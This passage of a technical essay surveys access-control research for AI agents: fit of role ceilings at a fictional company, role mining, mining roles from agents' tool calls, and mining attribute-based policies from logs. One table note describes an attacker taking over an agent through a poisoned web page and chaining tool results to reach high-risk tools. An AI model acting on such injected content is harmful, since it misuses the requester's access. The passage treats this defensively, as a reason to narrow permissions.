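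Applying the same idea to TechCorp's permissions, without the weights, is more informative than the 27.9% figure. It shows that the roles allow nearly all of the permissions a task needs but are poor at excluding the rest. For the average task, about 12.3 permissions are unnecessary, and the role allows 8.8 of them, or 71%.

The average also depends heavily on which departments the tasks come from. Noyan set that mix in advance and deliberately gave smaller departments more tasks than their share of headcount. If Engineering supplied half of the tasks instead of a quarter, and the other departments kept their relative proportions, the ceilings would remove only 24% of the points.

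### What happens when the company trims the role

An experiment in the September paper shows why it is difficult to remove the most dangerous permissions from the role itself, although Noyan designed the experiment to test a backup for the classifier. It uses rules that prohibit combinations of permissions that could leak data, such as reading a database and making web requests. When a department's ceiling contains a prohibited pair, the rule removes one of the two permissions before the task begins.

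Three ceilings contained such a pair, and each lost permission to make web requests, which is worth 3 points. This blocked 9 of Engineering's 150 tasks, 20 of Security's 90 and 28 of Data and Analytics' 90. Across the company, the rules removed about 7% of the points the ceilings had left and blocked nearly 10% of the tasks.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair, so they did not pose the danger the rules were meant to prevent. The 28 in Data and Analytics all needed to fetch something from the web and did not need an uploaded file, but they lost web access because every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files. It is impossible to tell from a role which of its permissions a given task will combine, so applying a rule to the role means treating every task as if it will combine the pair. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply while the agent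 works, when it tries to use the second permission of a pair, but has not tested this.

### Evidence from real companies

All of these numbers describe one fictional company, TechCorp, and one researcher wrote up its policy, permissions, risk tiers and results. TechCorp has only six roles, whereas real employees may hold several overlapping roles that administrators have changed over many years. The surplus could be larger or smaller in a real company.

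No public study appears to have measured how well agent tasks fit a real company's roles, partly because company data is hard to access. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) states that agents for company record systems cannot be evaluated on customers' production data, and uses complete, generated fictional companies instead. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) identifies role-based access as a key difficulty in testing enterprise agents, because what an agent can retrieve depends on whom it works for.

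Some benchmarks do include roles but design the tasks to fit them. *Can LLMs Help You at Work?* (Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company in which a language model drafted the access rules and experts checked them. The software picked an employee and generated a task under that employee's access restrictions. Counting ceiling violations among these tasks would mainly show how well the generator followed its instructions.

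Their data gives some support to the low estimate of what a task needs. The 500 tasks require three tools on average, and many of the tools resemble single permissions. For example, creating a code repository and telling a manager about it takes one tool to create the repository, another to look up the manager and a third to send the email.

Longer tasks may need more permissions. *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) has 1,150 expert-written tasks that take nine steps on average and up to 34, in an environment with 512 tools. An agent may call the same tool several times, so the number of steps doesn't translate directly into a number of permissions. The paper compares its benchmark with 12 others on matters such as the number of tools and steps, but not on whether the tasks fit anyone's role.

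They also found that giving agents extra, irrelevant tools had a negligible effect on how many tasks they completed. That may be one reason benchmark designers give little attention to surplus access.

Other tests examine how an agent behaves under given permissions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) keeps a request fixed while changing the permissions recorded in the company's systems, to see whether the agent acts accordingly. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests whether language models respect access rules when they write database queries, and criticises earlier work for representing roles as short text labels instead of enforceable rules. An agent could pass either test even if its role fits its task badly.

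Researchers have measured excess actions in agent software, though they have not done the same for the permissions in company roles. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published "skills" (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load) and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6%, contained actions beyond what the user's task required. The study compared the task with what the software does, so its count leaves out permissions that no software has tried to use, and a role can hold many of these.

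Records of real office work also exist, but they don't include permissions. *Top of the CLASS* uses 2,133 real conversations between users and chatbots to test whether a model can match each one to the right workflow. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a study of fit would need. It contains 852 tasks built from employees' sessions with an agent at an AI startup of more than 100 people, between March and May 2026. The sessions include logs of the agent's tool calls, and the tasks fall into seven classes, including engineering, finance and sales.

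Those classes describe the kind of work, however, and the benchmark does not report what access the employees held. Zhong and colleagues also removed tasks that failed a network-dependence check, which probably excluded many that relied on live company systems, where permissions matter most. They did not release the data because it contains internal files and conversations.

A company with similar logs could measure what share of a role an agent used on each task by matching each session's tool calls to the permissions of the employee who requested the work. It would still have to judge which calls were necessary. It would also have to examine sessions that failed for lack of access separately, because successful calls alone would make the role appear to cover everything the agent needed. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests also try alternative plans and check permissions that the agent held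 but didn't use.

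## Role mining: computing roles from existing access

TechCorp's role ceilings came from a written policy. Many companies have no policy that precise, but they do have a list of who can currently do what, and role mining computes roles from that list. Researchers developed it to help companies adopt RBAC without analysing every business process by hand. It mostly can't find smaller sets of permissions for agents than the ones administrators drew up, because a list of employees' access contains no information about tasks. It can find them if the input lists tasks instead of employees, but somebody first has to work out which permissions each task needs.

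### The role mining problem

Role mining starts from the user-permission relation (UP) of the RBAC model and looks for a user-role relation (UA) and a role-permission relation (PA) that would together produce it. UP can be written as a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission, where UP[u, p] is 1 if user u holds permission p and 0 otherwise.

UP is then the matrix product of the UA and PA tables, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, so role mining is a Boolean matrix decomposition. An exact decomposition always exists, because a company can give every user a personal role. The role mining problem is therefore to find the fewest roles that reproduce the list.

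In the invented company, two roles are enough to reproduce everyone's access exactly: {a, b, c, d} for Ana, Ben and Dee, and {b, e, f} for Cal and Dee. Because access is unchanged, agents keep the same over-grants as before, including the agent that summarises tickets for Ana (T1).

Any exact role-mining method carries unused permissions into the new roles, because those roles must reproduce the existing list of permissions. If employees leave 96% of their permissions unused, as Oso reported, the mined roles will include that 96%.

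Finding the fewest roles is also computationally hard. Vaidya, Atluri and Guo proved in 2007 that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm to solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the list. *Constrained Role Mining* (Blundo and Cimato, 2012) traces the proof to the older set basis problem, which is to find k basic sets such that every set in a given collection is a union of some of them. If the given sets are employees' permissions and the basic sets are roles, this is the role mining problem.

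Role mining can be restated as an equivalent graph problem, which Tripunitara (2024) credits to Ene and colleagues (2008) in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*. The graph has a dot for each user and each permission, and a line connects each user to every permission they hold. A biclique is a group of users and a group of permissions in which every user is connected to every permission. A role's permissions and its holders form a biclique, so role mining means covering all the lines with as few bicliques as possible. The minimum is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n^δ of the minimum, where n is the size of the input and δ is any number between 0 and 1.

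### Three ways to compute roles

Subset enumeration, which Vaidya, Atluri and Warner proposed in 2006, collects the distinct sets of permissions that users hold, adds the intersections of those sets, and counts how many users hold all the permissions in each candidate role. In the example, the distinct sets are {a, b, c, d} with three holders, {b, e, f} with two, and the full set with one. The only new intersection is {b}, which all four employees hold.

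A greedy rule then chooses among the candidates by repeatedly picking the one that covers the most entries not yet covered. Here it picks {a, b, c, d} first, which covers 12 of the 17 entries, and then {b, e, f}, which covers the other five. Taking all possible intersections can produce exponentially many candidates, so a faster version intersects only pairs. According to Tripunitara, the aim was to find "natural" groups of permissions, and the goal of using the fewest roles came slightly later.

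The graph method of Ene and colleagues shrinks the table before computing the roles. Two entries are compatible if a single role could supply both. Ana's a and Ben's c are compatible, because Ana also holds c and Ben also holds a. Ana's a and Cal's e are not, because a role that supplied both would let Ana read payroll. Every entry that is compatible with Ana's a is also compatible with Dee's a, so whichever role gives Ana the permission can give it to Dee as well. The algorithm therefore sets Dee's entry aside and looks for the next such pair. In the example, this reduces 17 entries to two, Ana's a and Cal's e, and each becomes a role.

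Larger tables may have entries left over. For these, Tripunitara lists every maximal biclique, meaning one that no further user or permission can join, and passes the list to an integer programming solver. The solver sets x_c to 1 if biclique c becomes a role and to 0 otherwise, and then minimises

Σ x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≥ 1 over the bicliques that contain entry e, for every remaining entry e.

The usual benchmarks are access lists that HP's research laboratory published. They come from firewalls, a mail and document server, the US Veterans Administration and similar sources. Blundo and Cimato give the sizes of the lists, and Tripunitara reports the fewest roles for them and how long the computation took on a 64-core server.

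| Access list | Users | Permissions | Cells filled | Fewest roles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 46 | 46 | 70% | 14 | under 1 s |
| Domino | 79 | 231 | 4.0% | 20 | under 1 s |
| Emea | 35 | 3,046 | 6.8% | 34 | under 1 s |
| Firewall 1 | 365 | 709 | 12% | 64 | 1 min 11 s |
| Firewall 2 | 325 | 590 | 19% | 10 | 1 min 52 s |
| Apj | 2,044 | 1,164 | 0.3% | 453 | under 1 s |
| Americas small | 3,477 | 1,587 | 1.9% | 178 | about 10 min |
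| Americas large | 3,485 | 10,127 | 0.5% | 398 | about 12 min |

These lists are easy to solve, even though the problem is hard in theory. Anderer and colleagues published a much harder collection of 37 lists in 2021, and Tripunitara found the exact minimum number of roles for only 22 of them. One of the other 15 has 9,371 entries but more than 45 million maximal bicliques, even after the shrinking step. On the largest list, with 1.3 million entries, about six days of computing produced 10,290 roles, although 3,000 are known to be enough. An older heuristic found 9,105 in under two minutes.

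Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2018), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, object to minimising at all. They argue that it compresses the list of existing access, which produces artificial roles that administrators struggle to interpret, and carries old mistakes into the new system. They instead treat the list as the noisy product of hidden roles and look for the roles that most probably produced it.

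In their model, β(r, p) is the probability that role r lacks permission p. A user lacks p only if every one of the user's roles lacks it, so the probabilities multiply. A share ε of the entries are exceptions that ignore roles altogether and equal 1 with probability q. Together,

P(UP[u, p] = 1) = εq + (1 − ε)(1 − Π β(r, p)),

where the product runs over the roles that user u holds. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each combination of roles is for each user, and then re-estimates β, ε and q given those likelihoods. It keeps the assignments vague at first and gradually forces them towards yes or no, which helps it avoid settling on a poor solution early. To choose the number of roles, Frank and colleagues mine from some of the users, give each of the others the roles of the most similar user, and see which number of roles makes the fewest errors.

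Suppose one of 200 support clerks can still read payroll because of a previous job. An exact method must preserve that permission. The probabilistic model can give it a low confidence score, so an administrator knows to check it, but the score doesn't show whether the permission is a mistake or a deliberate exception.

On Firewall 2, this method got 3.4% of the cells wrong for users it hadn't seen, compared with 19.5% for a greedy method. Low error rates mean less on sparse lists, where most cells are empty. HP's Customer list has 10,021 users and 277 permissions, and only 1.6% of its cells are filled. The five methods that Frank and colleagues compared got between 1.9% and 7.8% of its cells wrong for new users, while giving those users no access at all would have got only about 1.6% wrong.

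### What counts as a good set of roles

A company can often manage with fewer roles if it accepts a few differences between the old list and the new roles. The usual version of this problem is to find r roles that get at most k cells wrong. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* that this treats two different mistakes alike. Changing a 0 to a 1 gives someone access they didn't have, which is a security problem, while changing a 1 to a 0 removes access someone may need, which is an availability problem.

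The general version adds a second table that marks each cell as fixed or changeable. Fixing all the 0s prevents anyone from gaining a permission, and fixing all the 1s prevents anyone from losing one. A company could also mix the two, for example by fixing the 0s for payroll and file exports while letting the roles add a few harmless read permissions.

Crampton and colleagues also don't have to choose k in advance. For each number of roles, their program looks for the fewest possible wrong cells, and it keeps the combinations where lowering one number would raise the other. In their illustration, a company could have nine roles with no wrong cells, eight with two, six with three, or three with five. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the numbers of roles and wrong cells but only polynomially with the size of the list. They gave a commercial solver up to 10,000 seconds for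 each run on Healthcare, Domino and Firewall 2, and judged Americas large too big to attempt.

Their results on Domino, where only 4% of the cells are filled, matter for tasks because a table of tasks is also likely to be sparse. By the earlier estimate of 2.7 needed permissions out of 15, TechCorp's would be about 18% full, and the share would be lower for an agent with hundreds of tools. On Domino, a rule against adding access raised the number of errors by at most 2.5% compared with no rule, while a rule against removing access raised it by a factor of up to 53 when there were few roles. Keeping every 1 in a sparse table with only a few roles means turning many 0s into 1s. A company will usually want every task to keep working, so it would be choosing the rule against removing access, which can produce far more errors.

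Other goals count administrative effort instead of roles alone. Weighted structural complexity adds up the parts of a configuration:

w₁|R| + w₂|UA| + w₃|PA| + w₄|RH|

Here |R| is the number of roles, |UA| and |PA| count the 1s in the two tables, and |RH| counts the cases in which one role contains another. The weights reflect how much work each part causes. Blundo and Cimato report this sum with every weight set to 1. On Americas large, one of their methods produced 412 roles and a total of 91,936, while another produced 612 roles and a total of 35,099. The second method produced about 50% more roles, but its average role has 39 permissions instead of 212. A company that wants small bundles should therefore probably not minimise the number of roles.

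It could also cap the number of permissions in a role, which is the problem Blundo and Cimato address. The number of roles rises as the cap falls. But a cap doesn't determine which permissions belong together. With a cap of two, Ana's four permissions split into pairs in three ways. The pairs {a, c} and {b, d} suit T1 and T2 perfectly, {a, d} and {b, c} suit only T4, and {a, b} and {c, d} suit no task. The access list gives no basis for choosing among these splits. When a user has too many permissions for one role, the simplest method in the paper takes the first ones in the row.

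The cause is the data, so a better algorithm would not help. The same three people hold a, c and d, so no comparison between employees can separate these permissions, although no task needs all three. Permission b can be separated because Cal holds it as well. The roles {a, c, d}, {b} and {e, f} also reproduce the list exactly, and with them an agent exporting payroll for Cal (T3) could activate {e, f} alone and have no over-grants. But this solution has three roles instead of two and a structural complexity of 18 instead of 14, so role mining would not choose it under either of the usual goals.

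### Mining a table of tasks

The rows can represent tasks instead of people, with each 1 marking a permission the task needs. The same algorithms will then search for bundles that suit tasks. In the example, T1 needs a and c, T2 needs b and d, T3 needs e and f, and T4 needs b and c.

An exact fit takes four roles, because no role can supply two of T1's a, T2's d, T3's e and T4's b without an over-grant. For instance, a role that gave a to T1 and b to T4 would also give a to T4. The company could have written these four roles, one for each task, without any mining.

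Fewer roles are possible only with errors:

| Roles allowed | Fewest wrong cells with employees as rows | Fewest wrong cells with tasks as rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With three roles, the company can keep one each for T1, T2 and T3 and give T4 the roles for T1 and T2. T4 then also gets a and d, which it doesn't need, and has the same access Ana had. The company can instead leave T4 without a role, in which case it lacks both permissions it needs. Or it can use the roles {b}, {c} and {e, f}, so that T4 gets exactly what it needs, but T1 lacks a and T2 lacks d. Each solution has two wrong cells, but the first breaks no tasks, the second breaks one and the third breaks two. A company mining task roles would do better to count broken tasks and over-grants separately.

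Closely fitted roles lead to a problem administrators already know as role explosion, in which special cases multiply until there are nearly as many roles as users. Emea needs 34 roles for 35 users, and Apj needs one for every four or five users. How severe the problem becomes when roles are fitted to tasks depends on whether an agent can hold several roles at once.

If each task gets a single role, the company needs a role for every distinct set of permissions that its tasks need. TechCorp's 15 permissions allow 1,925 sets of two to four, the size Noyan describes as typical. Many tasks would share a set, but new sets would keep appearing.

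If an agent can combine roles, a company never needs more roles than permissions, because it can make each permission its own role. TechCorp could cover any task exactly with 15 such roles. But these roles would be permissions under another name, and the work would then be deciding which ones each task gets. The Customer list, which covers real employees, gives a similar result. Blundo and Cimato's best solution for it has 276 roles with 277 permission entries between them, so nearly every role contains a single permission. Users on that list hold between four and five permissions on average, in very varied combinations, and a table of tasks would probably look similar.

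This raises the question of whether tasks need roles at all. Noyan argues that companies no longer have to rely on roles to avoid the work of granting permissions task by task, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, still see a use for roles. They argue that a separate set of permissions for every task would be too specific to reuse and hard to review, whereas an administrator can read through a handful of roles.

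The larger obstacle is filling in the table, since companies rarely record which permissions each task needs, and a new task has no row at all. Frank and colleagues could match a new employee to a similar existing employee because both already had permissions to compare. A new task's permissions are unknown, so the match would have to rely on its description.

### Mining the tools that agents call

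One way to fill in the table is to let agents work and record what they use. Luo and colleagues did this with 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. They gave agents every tool, recorded the calls, and mined roles from the record in two ways. The first, based on the work of Vaidya, Atluri and Guo, looks for the fewest roles that account for the recorded calls. The second is an error-tolerant version from Crampton's group. They compared the mined roles with full access and with their own method.

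| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | High-risk tools in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Fewest roles | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Tolerated errors | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

The last column gives the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking control through one tool, such as one that reads a poisoned web page. The attacker reaches them by passing results from tool to tool, and the figure is for the worst possible entry point.

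The mined roles were both too wide and too narrow. They cut the number of tools by more than half but left most of the high-risk ones in reach, and the agents' task completion rate fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. Luo and colleagues explain that mining keeps many high-risk tools because agents call them often, and discards necessary tools that agents rarely call. This explanation fits the error-tolerant method well, but it fits an exact decomposition less well because that would give each task back every tool on its record. Some of the fall in completion may come from agents taking a different route on the second run.

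As with employees' logs, a record that an agent used a permission doesn't prove that it needed it. In one example, an agent had to find out from the logs why a software release failed and then file a bug report. It used a command-line tool to search the logs in 31% of the recorded runs, so a method based on frequency would treat that tool as necessary. When the experimenters took the tool away, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage and still finished the task. Taking away the cloud-reading tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

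Luo and colleagues therefore define need by experiment. They remove a tool in a sandbox, which is a copy of the environment that they can reset, and run the task again:

need for a tool = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

Testing every combination of tools would take far too long, so the method trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict the results of the rest. When most tools were missing, the model's predictions matched real runs 81% of the time, against 55% for predictions based on call frequency. The method then groups tasks into roles and stops adding roles once another one brings little improvement. A second model assigns each new task a role based on the task's description, and it was correct in about 95% of cases.

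Another test suggests that the labels matter more than the grouping. When the labels came from call frequencies instead of experiments, with everything else unchanged, the agents completed 69.5% of tasks, down from 78.2%, and the share of high-risk tools within their reach doubled to 31%.

This is good evidence that mining can produce roles for tasks, but only with an input that companies don't have on file. A company would need a resettable copy of its own systems. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones. Success fell to 71.3% on the benchmark with the most tools. The tasks take 6.8 steps on average, so a role with 9.9 tools probably still includes a few that a given task doesn't need. The four language models date from 2024, and newer ones are likely to be better at working around a missing tool, which would change which tools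 count as necessary.

Even perfect experiments might not settle which permissions belong in a row. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their programming interfaces. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, 30% to 33% of tasks have more than one minimal set of permissions, meaning a set that is enough for the task but would not be if any permission were removed. For Google the share is 3.2%. The alternative sets for a task always allow different operations, and they can differ greatly in breadth. Microsoft gives the same rating to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the separate addresses at which a program can request something) and one that reaches 355.

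Somebody has to choose between such sets before mining starts. Leaving the choice to an algorithm that minimises the number of roles would be risky, because it would tend to pick the set that many tasks can share, which may well be the broader one. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

### Guiding the search with business attributes

A common reply to the complaint that mined roles are arbitrary is to use what the company already knows about its staff. Frank and colleagues add a second term to the quantity their algorithm minimises:

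cost = misfit with the access list + λ × disagreement in roles among users who share an attribute

A larger λ pushes people with the same attribute towards the same roles. This helps only if the attribute has something to do with access, so they first measure its relevance to each permission:

relevance = 1 − h(p | S) / h(p)

Here h(p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, about whether a randomly chosen user holds permission p, and h(p | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the user's attribute S is known. A relevance of 1 means that the attribute fully determines whether the user holds the permission.

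They tried this on a large enterprise with 4,900 users and 1,300 permissions. An employee's organisational unit removed 87.8% of the uncertainty on average, while the job code, which they had expected to be highly relevant, removed only 49.7%. They then mined 30 roles using the unit as a guide. As they made the roles follow the units more closely, predictions of new users' access did not get noticeably worse at first. Beyond a certain point, errors rose and the roles became hardly any clearer.

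Roles like these are easier for an administrator to understand and assign to new staff, but they aren't narrower. If the unit almost determines the permissions, colleagues in a unit have nearly the same access whatever they are working on, and role mining can find little else in the list. TechCorp's ceilings also follow departments and are far wider than a typical task needs.

The method should be more useful if the rows are tasks and the attribute describes the work, as a ticket's category or a workflow's name does. It would then favour roles that match kinds of task. It would struggle with rare kinds, though, because almost any attribute seems informative when each value has few examples. Frank and colleagues mention an earlier study in which employees' last names appeared highly relevant to their permissions, and they ignore any value with fewer than ten observations. The same precaution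 would leave out an agent's unusual tasks, which are the ones where a company is least likely to know what to grant.

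## Learning attribute-based rules from access lists and logs

Role mining can use attributes such as an employee's unit to guide its search, but its output is still a fixed set of roles. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) policy mining instead produces rules based on attributes, such as "support staff may read tickets from their own region", which also cover people and tickets added later. In principle this suits agents, because a new task isn't in any access list but does have attributes such as a purpose, a customer and a requester. However, a rule that applies beyond the data it was mined from may allow access that nobody intended.

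### The mining problem

Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, presented what they believe was the first algorithm for this problem. The input is a list of grants, each naming a user, a resource and an operation, along with the attributes of every user and resource. The output is a set of rules, and each rule has four parts:

- a condition on the user, such as "works in support";
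- a condition on the resource, such as "is a ticket";
- the permitted operations;
- constraints that link user and resource, such as "the user's region equals the ticket's region".

Together, the rules must allow exactly the listed grants. A policy could always meet this requirement with one rule per grant, naming the user and the resource by ID, but it would be as long as the list and wouldn't apply to anyone new. Xu and Stoller therefore permit IDs only where no policy can reproduce the list without them. Among the remaining policies, they look for the one with the lowest weighted structural complexity, which here is the total number of attribute values, operations and constraints in all the rules.

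Finding the shortest policy is NP-hard, because a version of role mining is a special case of it. If IDs are the only attributes, each rule amounts to a role. The algorithm uses heuristics and doesn't always find it.

### From one grant to a rule

In a variant of the invented company, Ana does support for the north, Ben does support for the south, and Cal works in finance in the north. Each region has one ticket. Ana may read and close the northern ticket, Ben may read and close the southern one, and Cal may not read or close either, which makes four grants.

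The algorithm starts from a grant that no rule covers yet, called the seed, such as Ana's permission to read the northern ticket. It describes the user and the resource by their attributes, which gives the rule "support staff in the north may read tickets from the north". This rule has five elements (two user values, two resource values and one operation) and covers one grant.

The algorithm then generalises the rule. Ana and the ticket have the same region, so it replaces the two fixed values with a constraint that the regions match, which gives the rule "support staff may read tickets from their own region". It checks this rule against the list and finds that Ben may read the southern ticket, so the rule is valid. If the rule had allowed anything outside the list, the algorithm would have tried keeping one of the fixed values and, if that also failed, gone back to the original rule.

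From the same seed, the algorithm also builds a rule with every operation that Ana can perform on the ticket. It generalises this rule to "support staff may read and close tickets from their own region", which makes the read-only rule redundant. A merging step then deletes redundant rules and combines pairs of rules that have the same constraints, provided the combined rule grants only permissions in the access list.

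Next comes simplification, in which the algorithm drops any condition that it can remove without allowing a new grant. It can't drop "works in support", because Cal would then get the northern ticket. But it can drop "is a ticket", because this company has no other kind of resource. The measure of a rule's quality favours doing so:

quality = grants newly covered / size of the rule

The rule scores 4/5 with the ticket condition and 4/4 without it, so the final policy is "support staff may read and close anything from their own region". If the company later adds payroll files labelled by region, Ana will be able to read the northern ones.

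Xu and Stoller anticipated this problem and let an administrator mark attributes as unremovable. They tested the algorithm on three invented policies, for a university, a hospital and a project-management system, with 9 to 11 rules each. They expanded each policy into a list of grants and mined the list. The algorithm recovered every rule exactly when resource type was marked as unremovable. Without that mark, it dropped or replaced the type condition in eight of the 30 rules.

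They also mined rules from some of the users and resources and checked them on the rest. The rules for the university and the hospital had no errors, even when the algorithm was given only 10% of the users. For project management, the error was 11% with 10% of the users and fell to zero with 35%.

An extension of the algorithm checks the access list for mistakes. A grant left over from someone's previous job rarely fits a general rule, so it ends up in a low-scoring rule of its own, and the algorithm flags the grant for an administrator. When Xu and Stoller planted such errors, the overlap between the flagged and planted grants was at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrongly missing grants were harder to find, with an overlap as low as 0.63.

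These tests favour the method because each list came from a short set of rules, so there was always such a set to find. Xu and Stoller knew of no suitable public policy from a real organisation. As with exact role mining, even a perfect result preserves every grant on the list, including those nobody uses.

### From grants to logs

A log records use instead of entitlement, so it leaves out many unused permissions. It also leaves out permissions that people need but haven't used yet. Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, therefore let rules go beyond the log at a price:

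quality = (grants newly covered / size) × (1 − w × share of the rule's grants missing from the log)

The weight w sets the penalty for a rule that grants permissions not shown in the log. In the paper's example, a lecturer adds and reads scores in a course's gradebook, while a teaching assistant on the same course only adds them. The algorithm can restrict the rule to faculty, which takes five elements, covers two of the three logged grants and allows nothing beyond the log, for a score of 0.4. Or it can let anyone who teaches the course add and read scores, which takes four elements and covers all three logged grants but also lets the assistant read scores.

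If only these two people teach the course, the wider rule scores 3/4 × (1 − w/4). This is higher than the faculty-only rule's score when w = 1 (0.56) but lower when w = 2 (about 0.38). The university's original policy let assistants read scores, but the log contains no evidence of this.

Xu and Stoller set w based on their estimate of the log's completeness, c, which is the share of all permitted grants that appear in the log at least once. In their experiments w = 5c − 1.5, so w rises from 1.5 for a 60% complete log to 3.5 for a complete one. It rises because a grant missing from a more complete log is more likely to be one that isn't permitted.

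The tests used only synthetic logs. When the logs were at least 60% complete, fewer than 3% of the grants in the mined policies were absent from the original policy. The mined policies also missed fewer than 5% of the original grants at that level if the original policy was hand-written, but randomly generated policies required logs that were 80% complete. At 60% completeness, the mined policies' average overlap with the original was 0.95, compared with 0.6 for a policy that copied the log.

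Xu and Stoller infer from an earlier study of role mining that logs are typically at least 90% complete in practice. But the Oso and Cyera data suggest that workers use about 4% of their permissions in 90 days, which would make a 90-day log about 4% complete.

A company may not want the other 96% back, either. Xu and Stoller count a grant as excessive if it goes beyond the original policy, whether or not anybody needs it. Recovering unused grants is a success if the company wants to move its existing policy to ABAC, but if it wants least privilege, this brings back surplus permissions that were absent from the log.

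### When most requests never appear

Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, studied what he calls sparse logs, which contain less than 10% of all possible requests. A sparse log can still be complete, for example when a policy allows only 5% of possible requests and the log contains every allowed request.

His method, Rhapsody, developed with Weghorn and Basin, is designed to avoid rules that grant access more broadly than the evidence supports. He illustrates the problem with 48 employees in France and the US who may request a single permission. No French technician has ever requested it, yet "French staff may have this permission" looks like a good rule because three-quarters of French staff have requested and received it. The share among engineers is lower, at two-thirds, but their requests come from both countries.

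Many mining methods rank rules by confidence. A rule's confidence is the share of the requests it covers that the log shows as authorised. These methods would rank the French rule (0.75) above the engineer rule (0.67). Rhapsody also checks the subgroups inside each rule. If any subgroup of a reasonable size has low confidence, such as the French technicians (0), Rhapsody rejects the rule and searches for narrower ones. An administrator sets the thresholds for size and confidence. Like Saltzer and Schroeder, Cotrini Jimenez prefers a mistaken refusal to a mistaken grant.

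He used three real logs, two from Amazon and one from the university ETH Zurich. In the Amazon logs, about 7% to 10% of employees had requested access, according to the survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022). In most cases, Rhapsody's policies allowed over 80% of legitimate requests and almost no illegitimate ones. Xu and Stoller's method allowed close to 0% of legitimate requests. Methods based on confidence allowed more than 10% of illegitimate requests, unless he tuned them so strictly that they refused most legitimate ones.

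Researchers usually test a policy by hiding part of the log and checking whether the policy decides the hidden requests correctly. This is unreliable here because over 95% of the requests in these logs had been authorised, so a policy that allowed everything would score over 95%. Cotrini Jimenez therefore also tests policies on requests that don't appear in the log. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) uses the same test for Unicorn, a more general method that can also learn conditions on time and place.

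This problem affects a comparison by Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues (2020) in *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs*. Their method groups similar permitted requests and turns the attributes that are unusually common in each group into a rule. The table gives F-scores, which combine coverage and tightness into one number and are measured here against the decisions in the full log. The last column shows the F-score of a policy that allows everything, calculated from the numbers of permitted and refused requests.

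| Data | Xu and Stoller | Rhapsody | Karimi and colleagues | Allow everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, 0.1% sample | 66% | 45% | 74% | 16% |
| Hospital, 0.1% sample | 64% | 64% | 68% | 38% |
| Project management, 0.1% sample | no result in 24 hours | 54% | 51% | 16% |
| Amazon log from Kaggle | no result in 24 hours | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| Amazon log from UCI | no result in 24 hours | 76% | 99% | 68% |

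On the Kaggle log, Karimi and colleagues reduced about 32,000 requests to 20 rules, while Rhapsody needed 1,055. But the log contains only 1,897 refusals, and the 20 rules' F-score and accuracy are no better than those of a policy that refuses nothing. The rules may still refuse some of the right requests, but these scores don't show it. The UCI result is more convincing because nearly half of the requests in that log were refused, though the result covers only the eight most requested permissions. The university result suggests that Xu and Stoller's method does not always fail on small samples.

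### Predicting what people will use next

These studies all compare a mined policy with an existing policy or its decisions. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, instead treat a policy as a prediction of what people will need. They mine rules from an observation period and test them on the operation period that follows. A request the policy refuses in that period is an under-grant, and a permission it allows but nobody uses is an over-grant. This evaluation is much closer to what a task-scoped permission set requires.

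They used 4.7 million events from the audit log of an organisation on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The algorithm finds combinations of attribute values that often occur together in the log, makes each one a candidate rule and gives it a score:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

Coverage is the share of still-uncovered log entries that the rule allows. Excess is the number of other valid attribute combinations the rule allows, as a share of all valid combinations. A larger ω favours narrower rules. The algorithm keeps the best rule, sets aside the entries that rule covers and repeats until no entries remain.

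The log had 1,748 attributes, far too many to search. Sanders and Yue removed those that were either different or the same in every entry, then kept the 15 or 40 most common. They also grouped some values, for example by replacing internet addresses with states and countries. They found that the resulting policies had fewer over-grants and under-grants than policies from a role-based method, even with less data.

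Their measures are good for comparing methods but can make a policy look safer than it is. The over-grant rate is the share of unused combinations that the policy allows, and some experiments had billions of valid combinations. With one billion, a rate of 0.1% still means the policy allows about a million combinations that nobody used. The under-grant measure counts every request, so frequent requests dominate it and denying a rare but important task hardly changes it.

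### How long to record

Cloud providers offer a practical version of this idea. AWS records calls to its services in a log named CloudTrail, and its IAM Access Analyzer generates a policy from the calls an identity has made. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of AWS's guidance for agents, recommends using such a policy as a baseline and setting a separate ceiling that the agent can't exceed. It also recommends checking for unused access every quarter. It doesn't recommend how long to record calls, although the length can determine which tasks fail.

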